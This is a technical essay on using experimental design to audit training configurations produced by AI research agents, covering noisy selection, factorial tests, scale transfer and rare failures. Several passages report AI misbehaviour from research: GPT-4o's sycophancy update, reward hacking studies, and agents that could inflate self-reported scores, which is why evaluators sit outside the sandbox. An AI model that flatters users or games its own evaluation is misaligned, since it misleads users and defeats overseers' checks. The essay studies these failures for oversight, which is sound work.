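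### Whether variance is the right thing to explain

In the conference tribute *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) return to the question behind Sobol’'s work of how much of the uncertainty in a model's output each uncertain input causes. They argue that this question remains central for complex models with many inputs and is becoming more relevant as artificial intelligence spreads.

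On this view, the index's dependence on ranges is not a defect. If a hydrologist becomes twice as unsure about a soil parameter, that parameter should account for more of her uncertainty about a flood, even though the physics is the same. She can use the index to answer a well-posed question about which unknown to measure first. The critics mostly want different information, and none of them shows that an index measures variance incorrectly. Wever and colleagues want to know how much performance a setting could add, and Garouani and Barhrhouj want to know which way to move it.

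In practice, the two sides are divided over whether the distribution over the inputs describes anything real. For the hydrologist it describes her ignorance, but the settings of a delivered training configuration are known. A uniform distribution over learning rates is then a list of options that somebody found interesting. Nobody deploys a configuration drawn at random from that list, so the critics are right about this case.

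The defenders have a better case if the overseer is writing rules before the agent has chosen anything. Suppose she allows any learning rate within a tenfold range and any of four data mixtures. She doesn't know what the agent will pick, but she can estimate its habits from earlier configurations. She could then use an index based on those habits to estimate which permission contributes more to the spread of results. The index would have to allow for dependence between the two choices, since an agent that changes the data may well change the learning rate to suit.

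Razavi and colleagues propose extending the method with variogram analysis of response surfaces, which compares pairs of configurations that differ in one factor by a given distance. It measures how half the average squared difference in outcome grows with that distance. They say that a recent version gives more insight than Shapley-based explanations into curvature, interactions and scale, with much less computation, though the abstract gives no figures. For a learning rate on a logarithmic scale, the value at a distance of log 2 shows how much halving or doubling the rate typically changes the outcome. That is closer to what the overseer asked than an average over random redraws from the whole range. But it is still an average of squared differences over many starting points, so she would have to train her own configuration at the lower rate to learn whether halving it would help.

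## Applying these designs to configurations built by AI agents

An agent that delivers a training configuration has usually trained hundreds of variants first and logged the results. An overseer who wants to know what would happen if she removed one of the agent's changes can check the log before starting new runs. How much she learns from it depends on how the agent searched.

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small code repository, shows the search procedure in its simplest form. An AI agent edits one file, which holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop. It then trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the edit if the score improved and reverts it otherwise. It repeats this about twelve times an hour. The score is validation loss in *bits per byte*, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, which allows a fair comparison between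 models with different vocabularies. The agent may not edit a second file, which prepares the data and calculates the score. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

### Three searches and no interaction estimates

According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days, and roughly 20 of them helped. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. VentureBeat calls these improvements "additive" and says they carried over to larger models. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the second model as larger but still fairly small.

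Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran the loop with teams of agents, each with a speciality such as the optimiser or the data. The teams had three tasks: training a language model that fits in 16 megabytes (900 trials), training a 12-layer language model within 90 minutes (200 trials), and training an image classifier to 96 per cent accuracy as fast as possible (97 trials). The system kept 45 of the 1,197 trials. Another 592 ran properly but didn't improve on the best result so far. The remaining 560 crashed, broke a limit on size or time, or missed the accuracy requirement, as 81 of the 97 image trials did.

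The SkyPilot team, which makes a tool for launching jobs on many machines, gave Karpathy's setup 16 GPUs. In eight hours an agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. The team says the agent ran factorial grids and so caught interactions that a sequential search would miss, though the team has an interest in showing that many GPUs are better than one.

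None of these accounts includes an estimate of an interaction. SkyPilot's main example is a batch of runs that varies only model width, across six values. Its account also mentions a grid of three weight decays by four learning rates but gives no results for it.

It also describes one real interaction, between the final learning rate and the speed of the GPU. Three of the 16 GPUs were a faster type and fitted about 9 per cent more training steps into the five minutes. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training to 3 per cent of its peak sometimes beat 5 per cent on the slower GPUs, but always lost on the faster ones. The hardware also had a main effect, since identical configurations scored about 0.005 better on the faster GPUs. The largest improvement late in the search was about 0.001, so running an edit on a fast GPU could make it look better by five times that amount. The agent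 noticed this and began to confirm its best candidates on the faster GPUs.

### What the log measured

A log like this records a series of one-at-a-time tests against a baseline that changes whenever the agent keeps an edit. This resembles Frey's adaptive search, except that the agent invents new factors along the way, based on earlier results. Over twenty kept edits, the baseline takes on 21 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of those edits.

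The evidence in the log about an edit depends on where the edit comes in the path. For the first kept edit, the log has a run of the original configuration with that edit alone. For the last, it has runs of the delivered configuration with and without the edit, which is the comparison the overseer wants. For an edit in the middle, the comparison shows its effect when, say, nine other edits were in place and ten hadn't been written yet.

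Discarded edits can be useful. In the 16-megabyte task, the best score came in trial 750, and 150 more trials followed. Those that started from the winning version show the effect of adding one more change to it.

The log does not show that the edits are "additive", because gains recorded this way add up to the total whether or not the edits interact, as they do in tables that add changes one after another. To test whether two edits interact, someone has to run the later one without the earlier, and neither VentureBeat nor Kahn describes such a test. The evidence from the larger model is a single comparison of all 20 changes against none, so the 11 per cent gain is compatible with several of them doing nothing on that model, or doing harm.

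Ning and colleagues' agents could also edit older versions, so the log records each trial's parent, the version that the agent edited. But the log calculates each trial's change in score from the best result so far, and the system keeps only trials that beat that result. Suppose an agent edits a parent that is 0.0010 worse than the best version and improves it by 0.0008. The edit helped, but the system discards the trial because it is still 0.0002 worse than the best. To estimate an edit's effect, the overseer should instead subtract the parent's score from the trial's score.

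### Picking winners from noisy runs

Suppose that none of 700 edits has any effect, and that scores differ only because of seed noise. The loop still keeps an edit whenever its run sets a new record. Among random draws, the nth is the best so far with probability 1/n. Counting the baseline as the first draw, the expected number of kept edits is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Even without any real progress, the final record would also be about 3.1 standard deviations better than the configuration's true average. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes, well above six, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the total, though it could account for a few.

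The same calculation for Ning and colleagues' 90-minute task gives 4.9 kept edits in 200 trials, and the agents kept five. But the early gains were too large to be luck. The benchmark score rose from 0.1618 to 0.1695, then to 0.2029 and 0.2241. The fifth kept edit came 131 trials later and raised the score to 0.2244, which could easily be noise. In the 16-megabyte task, the best score improved by 0.000005 between trials 596 and 746, and by another 0.000036 by trial 750. The system warns an agent that its search has stalled when its last five trials all changed the score by less than 0.0005.

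A lucky record also makes the search reject good edits. If the record is 2.5 standard deviations better than the configuration's average, an edit with a true gain of one standard deviation beats the record in a single run only about 7 per cent of the time. Garry's List reproduces a chart of an earlier run of Karpathy's, which had 83 experiments and 15 kept edits. The caption says that every discarded edit "was correctly discarded", which can't be known from one run per edit.

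Hard limits create a similar problem. Ning and colleagues' fastest legal image classifier had a mean accuracy of 0.96008 over ten seeds, against a requirement of 0.96. That margin is less than one image on a test set of 10,000. If the ten-seed mean has a standard deviation of 0.0003, another ten-seed run of the same recipe would miss the requirement about 40 per cent of the time.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the bias directly in *Athanor*. They gave four agents 104 hours to post-train a language model with four billion parameters, that is, to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. From the second day, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, and over all 23 it was higher by 0.4 points on a scale of 100. This error is substantial compared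 with the gain of about 0.6 points from the last stage of the winning recipe.

The agents re-evaluated the same trained models, so their figure includes only luck in the evaluation. That is the luck that matters to someone who will use the trained model itself. An overseer who plans to retrain from the recipe also loses any luck from the original training seed, so she probably faces a larger bias.

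Fresh seeds don't correct for selecting edits that happen to suit the validation text. VentureBeat quotes a user who asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. An agent that tests hundreds of edits on the same text will tend to keep some that suit that text in particular, and those edits will do well on it with any seed. Detecting this requires data not used in the search. Zhou and colleagues had a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about. After 255 full evaluations, the agents had closed 99 per cent of the gap between the raw model and its vendor's own post-trained version on the tests they could see, and 97 per cent on the hidden ones. The small difference gives little sign of spoiling, at least in this campaign.

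All of these corrections require data on failed trials as well as successful ones. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied 77 record-breaking entries in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It notes that the contest keeps no record of failed ideas. Someone who sees only the 20 kept edits can't calculate how many to expect by luck. An overseer should ask the agent for every trial, including those that crashed.

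### Testing twenty kept changes

Suppose the overseer wants to know which of the 20 changes are worth having. The quickest useful step is to rerun the original and delivered configurations with, say, eight fresh seeds each, which takes 80 minutes on one GPU at five minutes a run. The reruns give an estimate of the total gain that selection hasn't inflated. They also measure the seed noise, s, which determines how large the later experiments need to be.

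After that she can treat each change as a factor with two levels, the agent's version and the original.

| Design | Runs | Time on one GPU | What it estimates | Standard error of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each change once | 21 | 1 h 45 min | Each removal from the delivered configuration | 1.41s |
| Plackett-Burman | 24 | 2 h | Main effects, if interactions are negligible | 0.41s |
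| The same, plus its mirror image | 48 | 4 h | Main effects, separate from two-factor interactions | 0.29s |
| Resolution IV fraction | 64 | 5 h 20 min | The same, plus sums of several two-factor interactions | 0.25s |
| Resolution V fraction | 512 | 42 h 40 min | Main effects and all 190 two-factor interactions | 0.09s |
| Full factorial | 1,048,576 | About 10 years | Everything | 0.002s |

The smallest Plackett-Burman design that holds 20 factors has 24 runs. The number of runs in an ordinary fractional factorial design is a power of two. At resolution IV, a 32-run design can hold at most 16 factors, so 20 factors need 64 runs. Mirroring the 24-run Plackett-Burman design serves nearly the same purpose with 48 runs.

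With 20 factors, a resolution V design has to estimate 211 quantities: the mean, 20 main effects and 190 two-factor interactions. A regular fractional design needs 512 runs to do this, because one with 256 runs can estimate all the two-factor interactions separately for at most 17 factors. A computer can instead choose an irregular set of not many more than 211 runs, but the estimates will be correlated and less precise.

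The resolution V design takes 512 runs, fewer than the 700 trials in the search that produced the changes. At about 90 runs an hour, the rate SkyPilot's agent achieved on 16 GPUs, the design would take under six hours and cost about $170. It would cost much more if each run took longer. A trial in Ning and colleagues' 16-megabyte task uses eight GPUs for up to 20 minutes, so 512 trials would take up to 1,365 GPU-hours.

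The number of runs needed depends on the noise. Suppose s is 0.002 and the overseer cares about effects of 0.001, the size of the best late improvement in SkyPilot's run. Detecting an effect that small with 80 per cent power requires a standard error of about 0.00036 or less. The 24-run design has a standard error of 0.0008 and would miss most such effects, while the 512-run design, at 0.0002, would detect them.

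But a main effect alone doesn't predict what removing change A would do to the delivered configuration. For that, she has to add A's main effect and its 19 interactions. Each estimate has its own error, so the standard error of the sum is √20 times that of a single estimate, or about 0.40s. Running the delivered configuration and the version without A 13 times each gives the same precision and requires no assumptions about higher-order interactions. Doing this for all 20 changes takes 21 × 13 = 273 runs, since every comparison can use the same 13 runs of the delivered configuration.

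So if she wants to remove one or two changes, direct tests are better. The 512-run design is worth running when she wants to choose among many combinations, for example because a licence problem or a failed code review might rule out any of several changes and she doesn't yet know which.

A faster compromise is to sort the 20 changes into five bundles of four and test the bundles with the 16-run resolution V design for five factors, which takes 80 minutes. If a bundle has a large effect, she can split it up and test its four changes. A bundle with no visible effect might contain changes that cancel each other out, but if nobody can explain those changes, she may be content to remove them together.

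### Edits that are not factors

All this assumes that the agent's log contains 20 separate switches. Kept edits are often something else.

Some edits change a setting that an earlier edit already changed. In the list that Garry's List reproduces, one kept edit shortens a limited attention window from a half to a quarter of the context, and the next shortens it to an eighth. The half, quarter and eighth are three levels of one factor. A design that treats the edits as two on-off factors includes the second edit without the first, a combination that is either meaningless or identical to having both.

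Other edits depend on earlier ones. In the 90-minute task, trial 7 switched all the attention layers to a faster routine, which left time to spare. Trials 20, 24 and 25 used that time to train on more text. In the log, trial 7 accounts for 0.0077 of the gain in benchmark score and trial 20 for 0.0334. But without the faster routine, the longer training would probably have run past the time limit. If the overseer reverted trial 7 alone, she would likely lose the whole run, so 0.0077 badly understates how much depends on that edit.

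Designers of experiments deal with this by redefining the levels. If the second factor is "train until the 90 minutes run out" instead of "train on a fixed amount of text", every combination can run. Its effect then includes the extra text that the faster routine makes possible, which is what an overseer with a fixed time limit would get. Karpathy's fixed five-minute limit works the same way.

An agent sometimes makes one edit only to keep another within the rules. In the 16-megabyte task, trial 587 added a term to the loss that the model minimises when it adapts during evaluation. This improved the score but made the submission 2,056 bytes too large. Trial 596 kept the idea and saved the bytes elsewhere in the source code. A design that measured only the score would give the byte savings an effect of zero, but an overseer who removed them would have a submission over the size limit. It therefore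 makes sense to treat the two edits as one factor.

Reverting an edit can also require writing new code. If a later edit rewrote the same lines, a person or an agent has to decide what the configuration would look like without the earlier one. Two people could write different versions and measure different effects. The overseer should read the "off" versions before the runs start, because they define the counterfactual as much as the edits do.

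Finally, a setting may not reach the training run at all. METR describes an AI system that found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. Any experiment on that setting would have measured noise. A quick check is to train for a few steps at each level of the setting with the same seed. If the losses agree to the last digit, the setting probably isn't reaching the run. Comments in the code can't replace this check because they may be out of date. In SkyPilot's best configuration, the batch size is 2¹⁸ (262,144) tokens, but the comment beside it still gives about 524,000, the value before the agent halved it.

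### When the agent also designs the experiment

An agent that can run 700 trials can also run a factorial design. If the overseer delegates the whole job, the agent also chooses the factors, their levels and the outcome, and the evidence suggests that agents choose factors and levels rather narrowly.

What an agent tries depends heavily on its instructions. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told his agent to look for ideas in another project that trains small models quickly. The agent again proposed a lot of tuning, but it also proposed changes to the architecture, some of which helped. Ning and colleagues compared ten agents with different specialities to ten with identical instructions. By their measure, the specialists proposed the equivalent of 135 distinct ideas in 200 trials, and the identical agents proposed 41. The researchers set the specialities before the run.

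Zhou and colleagues' agents had much more freedom, and within the first hour all four chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source of training data. It made up 76 to 87 per cent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 datasets in the pool and used 27, but they never compared two data sources under otherwise identical conditions. At hour 36 one agent trained a new model on other data, and its score stayed near 55 points while the team's best was near 62. But the better model had gone through several more stages of work, so the seven-point gap reflects both the data and the extra stages. An overseer who had doubts about the main collection's licence could not learn from the record how much performance the agents would lose without it.

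The agents also changed several things at once when a result looked urgent. One agent found that its model fell into repetition loops when it always chose the most likely next word, which the evaluator required on five of the six tasks. The agent began generating a quarter of its reinforcement-learning samples the same way, and rebuilt its set of training problems at the same time. The score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The change to the samples very likely helped, because loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18 and other agents improved after adopting it. But those agents were also training for longer, and the two changes in the original experiment are completely aliased, so nobody knows how much of the 7.6-point gain came from each.

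This is good engineering and weak experimental design, and human researchers do it too. Ning and colleagues tested two features of their own system, the specialist roles and the shared log of earlier trials, on the 16-megabyte task. These are the best scores after 200 trials, where lower is better:

| | With the shared log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist roles** | 1.0731 | 1.0774 |
| **Identical instructions** | 1.0745 | Not run |

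Both features seem to help, but without the missing cell it is impossible to tell whether the log matters more when the agents have different roles. Each cell also comes from a single search, so the 0.0014 difference between the two rows could be partly luck.

Of the choices in these designs, researchers have been most careful to keep the outcome out of agents' control. Ning and colleagues note that if a recipe reports its own time or accuracy, it can improve its score without improving the training, so their agents' code never calculates the official result. Zhou and colleagues keep the evaluator outside the agents' sandbox for the same reason.

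An overseer could similarly settle the rest of the design before any run starts. She can fix the list of changes, the version of the code that counts as "off" for each, the number of seeds and the formula for the analysis, and have a random-number generator assign runs to machines. The agent can then write the code and launch the jobs. It can't follow up a surprise halfway through, but she can let it do that afterwards on separate runs.

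Comparing the data sources would have taken a small share of the campaign's compute. Each agent's first full round of training took 4.4 to 8.5 hours on eight GPUs, or 35 to 68 GPU-hours, about 1 to 2 per cent of the campaign's 3,315. The comparison might even have needed no extra compute, because four agents were about to train the same model at the same time. If someone had given each a different main source and asked them to keep everything else the same, their first day of work would have provided the comparison.

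## Untested scales, unmeasured outcomes and rare failures

An agent that searches with five-minute runs is often preparing for a run that will take weeks. A *proxy run* is a small or short training run used to predict a large one. An agent can carry out every design described so far using only proxy runs, and the contrasts may then be accurate for the proxy but wrong for the model that the overseer has to approve.

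### Effects that grow or fade with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the same curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the validation loss, C is the compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can beat on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Solving for C gives the compute that each family needs to reach a given loss. If ℓ stands for L − 1.9, the LSTM's requirement divided by the transformer's is proportional to

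ℓ^(−(1/0.067 − 1/0.093)) ≈ ℓ^(−4.2)

The transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target gets stricter. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute at ℓ = 3.4 (the combined gain that fell short of a predicted 21.7) and 29 times as much at ℓ = 2.5. An agent comparing the two on short runs would correctly pick the transformer but badly underestimate its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do harm at small scale but help at large scale, and a search on small-scale proxies would discard them.

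Most of the other changes they tested seem to be worth about the same at every size. Reverting four later components to their older versions only changed the transformer's exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. But they reverted all four at once, so a component that gains value with scale could have hidden one that loses it. Extrapolation is also fragile. They estimate the total gain over the LSTM at 2023 compute budgets at 3,360 times, but changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction moves that figure to 485 or 35,860, even if the curves still agree at a compute level they tested.

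Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of Muon, the optimiser in Sengupta's study, persists in larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimisers with AdamW, the standard choice, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately on the smaller models and extrapolated its settings to the largest. The best optimisers, Muon among them, were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at the smallest size but only 1.1 times at the largest. Muon led when models saw relatively little text per parameter, but two rivals overtook it at eight times the usual amount.

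Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They attribute the mixed results of earlier studies mainly to how people choose hyperparameters for large models. In their own runs, the advantage held when they used a rule to adjust the learning rate and weight decay to the model's width, and quickly vanished when they didn't.

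The rule, called µP, is based on how far one training step moves a layer's output. Adam-type optimisers change each weight by roughly the learning rate. Each output sums contributions from all d inputs, and the changes tend to push in the same direction, so the output moves by about d times the learning rate. Doubling the width therefore means halving the learning rate to keep the movement the same. Muon normalises the whole matrix of changes, so for a square layer the same learning rate works at any width. According to *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), µP has transferred settings from a proxy with about 40 million parameters to a model with 6.7 billion, using about 7 per cent more compute.

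Small errors in these settings matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate could cancel Muon's whole advantage. Such errors probably explain part of the disagreement, but they may not explain all of it, since Wen and colleagues did scale their settings by a fitted rule, and their figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount of text.

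Settings also matter more in small models than in large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The number of settings that effectively mattered fell towards one as models grew. So a sensitivity analysis on small proxies is likely to give larger total indices than the full-size run would. Comparing two architectures on small proxies can also end up measuring how well each was tuned.

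Lourie and colleagues applied this to the question of whether a transformer should normalise before or after each block. They ran between 128 and 512 configurations of each version at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and normalising before was better across that range. Beyond that range, normalising after eventually did better if the fitted curves could level off at different losses, but normalising before stayed ahead if both had to level off at the same loss. They favour normalising before, partly because normalising after was harder to tune at every size.

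### Making scale a factor

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later training stage that uses pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. They ran the same nine combinations of learning rate and β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, then ranked the combinations by their scores on chat benchmarks.

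The rankings of the nine configurations agreed between the two smallest models (a correlation of 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the two groups was negative (−0.72 to −0.13), so settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one. Each configuration had only one seed, and nine are few for a ranking. At 0.6 billion parameters, two AI judges ranked the same answers in conflicting orders. But the judges agreed closely at 1.7 billion, and that model's rankings also correlated negatively with those of the larger models.

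The best configuration also depended on the data. Mahadik and colleagues took the configuration that scored best on one preference dataset and checked its rank on another, on a scale from 0 for the best of the nine configurations to 1 for the worst. It scored 0 on the smallest model, 0.25 and 0.67 on the next two, and 1 on both of the largest. An overseer who replaced a doubtful data source and checked the settings on the smallest model would conclude that they carried over, but the same settings would be the worst of the nine on the 8-billion-parameter model.

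Shortening the run distorted the ranking less than shrinking the model did. After about 30 per cent of training, the ranking on a combined score from all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. But Wen and colleagues warn that optimisers can change rank late in training as the learning rate falls, so a short run is safer for choosing a learning rate than for choosing an optimiser.

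The overseer can add scale to a factorial design as one more factor by running the same combinations at two sizes. The interaction between a change and scale then measures how the change's effect differs between the sizes. She has to decide what "larger" means, such as four times the parameters and four times the text. Hardware can count as well, since SkyPilot's agent found that the best final learning rate depended on the type of GPU. The levels of the other factors should be rules where a fixed value would be a different choice at each size. For example, a learning rate could be set as "0.002 at the proxy's width, scaled by µP" instead of 0.002 at every width.

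Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.040 in the proxy and by 0.025 in a model four times as large. If the gain keeps shrinking by 0.015 with each fourfold step, it will be 0.010 at 16 times the proxy's size, and at 64 times the proxy's size the change will raise the loss by 0.005. Suppose also that each measured gain has a standard error of 0.004. The prediction at 16 times is 2 × 0.025 − 0.040, so its standard error is √5 × 0.004, or 0.009. At 64 times it is √13 × 0.004, or 0.014. With errors this large relative to the predicted effects, the overseer can't tell at either size whether the change helps.

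A third size would show whether the straight line is reasonable. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few well-separated sizes over many close together, and in their case study they fitted curves to two sizes and checked them on a third. When parameters and text grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the size. A 16-run design on a five-minute proxy takes 80 minutes. At four times the size it takes over 21 hours, and at 16 times the size a single run takes that long. So she might run the whole design at the two smaller sizes, and at the third run only the delivered configuration, with and without the change she doubts.

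### Outcomes that nobody measured

Validation loss is itself a proxy for what people want from a model. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but the relationship holds only while the training text stays the same. If the overseer drops a data source and the loss doesn't change, the model may still have lost an ability. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, the configuration with the lowest validation loss was on average about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst on the chat benchmarks.

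A company can measure much more than a model's loss and still miss an important outcome. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

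OpenAI says its staff often test many small adjustments independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to sycophancy because together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

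As an invented example, suppose the main reward signal has a weight of 1 and each of three new signals has a weight of 0.3. The main signal's share of the total weight is 77 per cent with one new signal, 63 per cent with two and 53 per cent with three. If sycophancy rises sharply once the share drops below 60 per cent, adding any one or two of the new signals does not trigger the rise, but adding all three does.

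A factorial design estimates effects only on measured outcomes, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes would therefore have produced scores only on mathematics, coding, safety and user approval. Sycophancy could even have raised the approval scores, since OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new model. A factorial analysis of approval might have given stronger support for the sycophantic combination than separate tests did.

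OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, so including a sycophancy test could have exposed the problem. The factorial design would then have been useful for finding which changes to remove. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the numbers looked good. It later said this was the wrong call and promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.

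OpenAI's account of the interaction is unconfirmed because the company published no sycophancy scores for the separate changes. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts more weight on the thumbs-up signal, which he thinks was probably too easy for the training to over-optimise. If he is right, the sycophancy was mostly a main effect and removing that signal alone would fix it, whereas on OpenAI's account removing any of several changes might help. Lambert also argues that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its evaluations.

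Reading the training data can't replace the missing measurement. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines OLMo 3, an open language model that became more sycophantic during its DPO stage. The researchers had an AI judge label the preferred and rejected answers and trained detectors for sycophancy, but found very little of it. Removing 30,000 of the most suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. Most preferred answers came from a strong model and most rejected ones from a much weaker one, so the training may have taught a difference between the two models that isn't visible in any single answer.

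An experimenter can't list every outcome in advance, but she can save the trained model from every run. Anyone who later thinks of a new test can apply it to the 16 saved models and calculate all 15 contrasts without retraining. Storage limits this approach. Mahadik and colleagues released their runs' scores on eleven benchmarks but left out the models because of their size, so outsiders who want a twelfth benchmark would have to retrain the models. Testing also takes compute, and accounted for 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours in that study.

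### Crossing training choices with misbehaviour

Few experiments measure misbehaviour as the outcome of a crossed design. The clearest numbers come from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which studies training that makes a model's answers more consistent. The researchers applied seven versions of this training to four models that each already had a particular fault. In the table, a comparison counts as a fall if the fault weakened after training.

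| Fault in the starting model | Comparisons | Falls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples) | 160 | 115 | 72% |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | 173 | 86 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 43 | 25% |

The fourth fault was *reward hacking*, or earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Two of the seven methods almost eliminated it, reducing it in 95 to 100 per cent of comparisons.

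The three rows total 244 falls in 507 comparisons, or 48 per cent. Consistency training usually weakens one fault and strengthens another, but an analyst with only the total would conclude that it has no effect on misbehaviour. The reported significance tests treat the comparisons as independent. Those that share a starting model probably aren't, so the tests overstate the strength of the evidence, though a gap between 72 and 25 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

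*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trains a model on questions marked by a program that accepts some wrong answers. It crosses two features of this reward, the share of wrong answers the program accepts and how widely the same wrong answers pass across different questions. The study reports that the second feature can both suppress and amplify reward hacking.

The design also had to avoid aliasing. A marking program that accepts more wrong answers also makes the untrained model more likely to produce one by chance, so the effects of these two changes would have been inseparable. The experimenters therefore gave the untrained model the same total probability of producing an accepted wrong answer in every cell. As a result, each accepted wrong answer starts out less likely when the program accepts more of them, and the experimenters attribute a slight decline in hacking along that factor to their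 design. An overseer whose agent loosened a marking program would face both effects at once, so she would need a different comparison.

Other studies change one thing at a time. *SimHack* (2026) compares when reward hacking begins under training recipes that differ in learning rate, number of answers sampled per question or question order. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 training runs, each emphasising or suppressing one of 20 values, such as mentorship. The neutral baseline scored 2.61 on a sycophancy scale from 0 to 6. Of the 20 runs that emphasised a value, 19 scored above the baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one scored below it.

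38 of the 40 runs had confidence intervals that overlapped the baseline's. A lucky baseline can't explain the overall pattern, because it would shift all 40 comparisons in the same direction. But no run emphasised two values together, so the design can't show whether several small increases add up to a large one, as they may have in GPT-4o.

### Measuring what leads to failure

A variance share can also hide a rare failure in a measured outcome. Suppose one configuration in a thousand combines settings in a way that raises the loss by 0.2, twice the average effect of experts in Sengupta's study. This adds about 0.001 × 0.2² = 0.00004 to the variance. Ordinary differences between configurations contributed about 0.0036 in that study, so the failure's share is about 1 per cent. If the failure instead raises the loss from 3.8 to 8, it adds about 0.018, about five times the ordinary contribution.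 The share depends on how far the measured outcome moves, which may have little to do with how much people care about the failure.

One remedy is to choose a threshold and replace the outcome with a variable that is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of failure, the variance of this variable is p(1 − p), and the first-order index becomes

Sᵢ = Var(P(failure | Xᵢ)) / [p(1 − p)]

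When the output is whether a failure occurs, the first-order index measures how much the chance of failure depends on factor i alone, and the total index changes in the same way. If the three reward signals are independently on half the time, and failure occurs only when all three are on, the chance of failure p is 1/8. That chance is 0 with the first signal off and 1/4 with it on, which gives a variance of 1/64. Dividing by the total variance, p(1 − p) = 7/64, gives a first-order index of 1/7, or 14 per cent. The total index is 4/7, or 57 per cent. Any factor that plays no part in the failure gets zero for both.

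Each factor seems to matter less on its own as failure requires more changes. When failure requires six changes instead of three, each factor's first-order index falls to 1/63, while its total index is still 51 per cent.

The overseer can also start from the failing runs and check which changes are more common in them than in all runs. In the three-signal example, each signal is on in every failing run but only half of all runs, while an irrelevant change is on in about half of each group. PED-ANOVA makes the same comparison using the best runs.

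Both approaches need some failures to analyse. If one configuration in a thousand fails, a set of 512 random configurations has only a 40 per cent chance of including any. Engineers who study rare accidents often find the worst tenth of cases, sample more cases like those, and repeat the process with the new sample. Three rounds reach events with a probability of one in a thousand using a few hundred cases. This works if the score gets gradually worse on the way to failure. In the invented example, sycophancy jumps at a threshold, so the score might not get worse until all three signals were on.

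### Covering every combination of a few factors

When the overseer mainly wants to know whether some combination breaks the system, she can give up on estimating effects. A *covering array* of strength t is a set of runs in which, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once. Software testers use them to find bugs. Here is one of strength 2 for four on-off changes:

| Run | A | B | C | D |
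|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

The five runs are the original baseline and the full configuration with each of the four changes removed in turn. An agent may well have run these already. They include all four on/off combinations of any two changes. A full factorial design would take 16 runs. Testing the baseline and each change alone also takes five runs, but no run has two changes on together.

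If A and B clash, only runs 4 and 5 fail, and no other pair fits that pattern. If the failure comes from using A without B, only run 3 fails. C without B and D without B would fit that result equally well, so she would need another run or two to decide.

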